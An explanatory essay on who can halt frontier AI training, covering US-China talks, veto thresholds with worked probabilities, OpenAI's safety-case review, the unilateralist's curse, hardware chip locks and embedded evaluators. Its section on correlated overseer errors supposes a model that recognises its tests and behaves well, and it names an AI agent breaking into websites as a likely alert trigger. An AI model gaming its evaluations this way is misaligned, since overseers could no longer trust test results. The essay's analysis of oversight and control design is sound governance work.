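### How far Washington and Beijing had got

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit training. They held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

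In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared tests would help both countries recognise a dangerous model, but not a dangerous training run.

The incident channel lacks basic rules. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be one likely trigger for an alert.

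Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the promise. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China supported human control of AI in general in its account of the meeting but mentioned no specific military limits. Even if it were binding, the agreement would not limit which models either country could train.

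Trump's own position is unclear. In Shenzhen he told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he said shortly afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and also spoke of "joint guardrails". He may mean that he would accept a bargain with Xi but not a global body. He has also said that he won't accept rules that destroy "trillions of dollars of value", which a halt to frontier training very likely would.

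聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the next US-China AI dialogue. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at an event reported by VOA that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they still have to settle tariffs and their trade truce.

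## Which decision rules change who can halt, and at what cost?

An agreement between the United States and China would need a rule for what happens when they disagree, as does a company's safety committee. A veto preserves whatever happens by default, so members who want to halt a training run may only need to skip the vote if the run requires continued approval, but they have to win a vote if the run continues until members stop it.

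### What happens if nobody acts

If an agency can block a model but developers don't need its permission to sell one, the model goes on sale when the agency has too few staff to act or its officials can't agree. If developers need a licence, the same staff shortage or disagreement keeps every new model off the market.

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a post by a former White House staffer, argues that the United States had drifted into licensing by June 2026. The testing programme was officially voluntary, but nobody, including the officials, knew what would persuade the government to accept a general release. The post predicted that the government would refuse every release until someone wrote a standard. It adds that staff at CAISI, the government's testing body, had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period.

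The prediction was too pessimistic, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both generally available by about 9 July. But the reasoning applies to anyone who decides whether to approve models without a standard to follow. An official who approves a model that later does harm gets the blame, while the downsides of a refusal fall on other people.

Hassabis proposed a standards body in July, funded by the laboratories and backed by the government, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The laboratories would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Amodei had instead argued in June for a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

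Under the compulsory version of Hassabis's plan, the standards body could hold back a model by not finishing its tests, whereas an agency that can only block models has to find a reason and act on it. If a model counted as approved after 30 days without a decision, the standards body would also have to act to stop it.

Some rules can halt work without an official's decision. Amodei wants a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor, which he compares to "a control rod" (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Developers can't persuade an official to waive a delay that applies to every model, but the delay holds up safe models for as long as dangerous ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently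 ban superintelligent AI. If it passed, resuming that work would require a new law.

### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. The developer has to make the argument, so missing evidence counts against going ahead.

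OpenAI has begun to apply this idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning (RL) run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes it harder to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Altman had said two weeks earlier that OpenAI already wrote safety cases before RL runs it expected to meaningfully improve a model's abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

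*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's approval process for training runs. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The board's safety committee can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run.

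The head of safety gains the most from a rule requiring unanimous approval, because one refusal halts the run even if every other reviewer wants to continue. The training team loses, because doubts now count against continuing. But the reviewers work for the chief executive, who could replace one who refuses, so the veto depends on the board's willingness to protect it. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them, though perhaps still not enough.

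A developer could also get round the rule by using a model in ways the rule doesn't cover. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines apply to RL training but not to internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) partly closes that gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to employees' everyday work, and another before it reaches customers.

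An approved run continues unless someone intervenes. OpenAI's guidelines make one exception, an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The pause helps when engineers miss an alert, but not when they see it and wrongly let the run continue. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders looked at the suspicious scans and decided that a stop was unnecessary.

### How many votes should stop a run?

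Letting any one overseer veto a run makes it easy to stop a dangerous run, but equally easy to stop a safe one. For example, suppose five overseers judge a run independently. Each wrongly votes to stop a safe run 5% of the time and fails to vote to stop a dangerous run 30% of the time.

When any one of them can stop the run, a safe run continues only if all five get it right, so the chance of a wrongful stop is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. A dangerous run continues only if all five miss the danger, which happens with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. For a rule that needs at least k votes, the chance of a stop is

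*the sum, for j from k to 5, of C(5, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ʲ,*

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to pick j overseers out of five, and p is each one's chance of voting to stop. That chance is 0.05 for a safe run and 0.7 for a dangerous one.

| Votes needed to stop the run | Safe run stops | Dangerous run continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 47.2% |
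| 5 | Almost never | 83.2% |

Requiring a unanimous vote to halt a run is a very poor way to catch danger, even though each overseer is right most of the time. Requiring two votes instead of one is a much better tradeoff, because it cuts wrongful halts by 90% and lets through about three additional dangerous runs per hundred.

The best threshold depends on how common dangerous runs are and how much harm they do. If one run in 100 is dangerous, requiring two votes to halt a run is best when missing a dangerous run is between about 16 and 710 times as bad as stopping a safe one. Above that range, one vote should be enough. Someone who thinks missing a single dangerous run could be catastrophic can therefore reasonably accept the one-vote rule, even though it stops more than a fifth of safe runs.

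The same numbers apply to a rule that requires four of the five overseers to approve, since two refusals then stop the run. But under this rule, an overseer who is ill or hasn't read the file counts as refusing. If each overseer fails to answer in time in one case out of ten, wrongful stops rise from 2.3% to 15.6%, while missed dangers fall only from 3.1% to 2.1%.

#### When the overseers make the same mistake

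All of this assumes that the overseers err independently. If all five read the same report and always vote alike, they stop 5% of safe runs and miss 30% of dangerous ones under every threshold, just as a single overseer would.

Even partial dependence between overseers' errors can greatly increase the share of dangerous runs that go unstopped. Suppose that in 20% of dangerous runs the model recognises its tests and behaves well, so all five overseers miss the danger. In the other 80%, each overseer misses it independently 12.5% of the time. Each overseer's overall miss rate is still 30%, but the rule that lets any one of them stop the run misses 20% of dangerous runs, compared with 0.2% if all their misses were independent. The three-vote rule is only slightly worse, at 21%. Adding a sixth overseer would help only if that overseer looked at different evidence.

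Pressure can also bias everyone in the same direction. If a rival's release is imminent and all five own shares in the company, each might miss 60% of dangers instead of 30%. A three-vote rule would then let 68% of dangerous runs continue. OpenAI's senior reviewers are vulnerable to both problems because they judge the same safety case and work for the same company. The dissenting report helps with the shared evidence but not the shared incentive.

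### When the most mistaken judge decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. Even if all the members want what is best for everyone, the group acts too often, because the member who most overestimates the benefits goes ahead. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

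In one model of unilateral action, each agent estimates an action's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then wrongly acts with probability p, about 16%. With N agents, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or about 58% for five agents, even if none of them is reckless or greedy.

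When five laboratories each decide whether to publish the weights of a dangerous model, the most optimistic one determines whether the weights are released, even if the other four wisely decline.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one member can block a joint effort. Bostrom and his colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr. After he died, the goddess of the underworld agreed to release him if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed dead. Similarly, if any of five overseers can halt a run, the most pessimistic of them decides, and the group halts too often.

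Both versions can operate at once. A laboratory with many veto holders will halt too many of its own safe runs, while its least worried rival continues a dangerous one. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Giving one company more internal vetoes won't solve that problem.

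A mistaken halt is also easier to undo than a mistaken release, because a laboratory can restart a run from a checkpoint but can't recall published weights. Bostrom and his colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder for actions that people can undo, though it still wastes effort and may lead people to keep reversing each other's decisions. That is a reason to let one person order a short halt but require several to agree before anyone publishes weights.

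#### Correcting for the curse

Agents can share their evidence before they decide, and each can correct its own judgement by asking what it would mean if it were the only one in favour of acting. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally likely, two agents do best if each acts only on an estimate above 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1.

A majority vote works well too, but somebody has to decide who gets a vote. Limiting it to those who can take the action may favour the action's supporters, because people who thought it was a bad idea never acquired the means. A vote among frontier laboratories would have this flaw, since it would exclude anyone who declined to build such models because of the danger. Arguably, a laboratory that would ignore a defeat shouldn't vote, because it would influence the others without accepting any limit on itself.

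Scientists have shown such restraint before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The moratorium held until a conference in February 1975 produced safety guidelines.

Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that acting alone has usually done more good than harm. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. But the objection is strong when the lone actor reveals a danger instead of creating one, because a rule that discouraged an employee from disclosing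 a hidden risk would deprive every other overseer of evidence.

### Chips that stop without joint permission

Hardware could enforce a voting rule without relying on a company to obey it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips in tamper-resistant cases, with an additional processor that checks what the chips are doing. The processor would accept new rules only with digital signatures from designated approvers, probably a few major states or blocs. Each set of rules would expire after, for example, three months, and a chip without current rules would lock.

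Their basic design uses different thresholds for different decisions, and a later version could add a fallback for small computations:

| Decision | Signatures needed | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt new rules | All approvers | Any one approver |
| Extend the current rules | For example, a majority | Enough approvers to deny a majority |
| Run a small computation under the fallback | None | Nobody |

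An approver who can veto new rules can also halt training because the old rules expire, and the chips lock if the approvers sign neither new rules nor an extension. If the old rules never expired, the approver least worried about AI could block every attempt to tighten them while training continued.

If an extension needs m of n signatures, then n − m + 1 refusals stop the chips. When every signature is required, one refusal is enough, so any approver can demand concessions in return for signing. An approver might also find a way to free its own chips from this requirement and then refuse to sign, so that only its rivals' chips stop. If one signature is enough, no approver can block an extension alone, but one could publicly sign stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

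Aarne and Petrie suggest several defences against secret extensions. Chips could prove which rules they are running, although a state might hide chips and claim to have lost them. Each approver's signing key could be stored in a device that will not sign two conflicting versions. A majority rule makes secret extensions harder, but if there are only three approvers, two can collude against the third.

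The approvers could also adopt new rules by a k-of-n vote instead of unanimously. If 67 of 100 votes are enough to pass a change, a state needs 34 votes to block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie put the number needed to block at n − k, which here is 33, one too few.) The winning side could slow a type of chip that mainly one country uses, or pressure a leading country to share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto. Smaller states might have to share a seat.

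The fallback would make a halt less disruptive. Small clusters with slow outside connections could run anything, and chips could keep running models that the approvers had already accepted as safe. Governments could then stop frontier research without switching off the services that hospitals and businesses rely on. They might also be more willing to accept being outvoted. A fallback that nobody can revoke would protect users from censorship, but nobody could shrink it if better algorithms made small clusters dangerous. Aarne and Petrie expect such a fallback to be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

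The approving states would gain power over chips in one another's territory. Developers and countries without a seat would lose power, and even an approving government could no longer change the rules for chips in its own territory. A government could leave by making chips without the extra processor, but this would take time and give the others a chance to react.

Whoever designs the hardware could also capture the system by hiding a backdoor in it. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs each supply a processor for the device, which would lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors could also test a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with, testing one in every 1,000 of all devices would give inspectors a 63% chance of catching at least one.

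Locking chips could also help a state that secretly escapes the rules, because honest states may need time to unlock their own chips while the cheat builds a lead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that only checks what chips do would probably be more stable than one that enforces rules on them, because other states could respond as soon as they caught a violation. But such an agreement would have no automatic halt, so anyone who wanted to stop a run would again have to persuade its owner.

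### Evaluators who can see but not stop

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer. Anthropic committed in September to giving them offices, access badges and company laptops so they could monitor safety practices, and OpenAI promised to match the commitment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This access would not let evaluators end a training run unless they also had the authority to order a halt.

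As Gupta describes Amodei's proposals for legislation, government-approved tests and third-party audits could block a deployment, while embedded evaluators would have the separate job of verifying what the company says. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that state agencies or licensed third parties would do the compulsory testing.

Evaluators who can only report may still prevent many dangerous runs from continuing. Suppose their findings cut each of the five overseers' chances of missing a dangerous run from 30% to 10%. Under a three-vote rule, the share of dangerous runs that continue falls from 16.3% to 0.9%. That is better than lowering the threshold to two votes, and it doesn't stop any more safe runs. However, the overseers now all depend on the same findings, so if the company misleads the evaluators, all five may well be wrong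 at once.

Like the auditor in the White House accord, evaluators have more influence if they report to the board or a regulator as well as to management, because managers then lose control of the evidence.

The right to stop a run would give an evaluator much more power and the chief executive less. But the company would have a stronger motive to hire a lenient evaluator, restrict its access or move sensitive work to a site it can't visit. A right to delay a run for a few days while the board decides might provoke less resistance. For either right to have much effect, somebody other than the developer should choose the evaluator and decide whether to renew its contract.

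Industry bodies raise the same worry. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three rivals may monitor one another, but they also share an interest in standards that all three can meet. Hassabis wants independent experts to hold a majority on his proposed body's board, which would help, although the laboratories would still fund the body.

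### Emergency orders that lapse

A time limit lets a rule use one threshold for starting a halt and another for continuing it. Suppose any one of the five overseers can stop a run for three days, after which it resumes unless three vote to keep it stopped. The overseers still interrupt 22.6% of safe runs, but almost none stay stopped after the vote. The delay averages about 16 hours across all safe runs, which is small for a run that takes months.

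The rule works much less well if the overseers learn nothing during the three days. They then vote as they would have at the start, and 16.3% of dangerous runs continue. If they test the model and each overseer's chance of missing the danger falls to 10%, only about 1.1% continue. An emergency power therefore needs evaluators who can start work at once.

The default matters again when a court or panel reviews the order. If the order lapses unless the reviewers confirm it, the official has to produce evidence quickly. If it stays in force until a court suspends it, as California's state agency proposed in November, the developer has to persuade the judge.

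The rule lets the official issue an order quickly and gives the reviewers the final decision. The developer loses revenue and may have to bargain to get it back, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after an order that stated no reasons. A three-day limit won't prevent that kind of abuse if the official can issue a new order every third day. The rule would have to require new evidence for each renewal, and someone other than the official would have to judge whether it was new.
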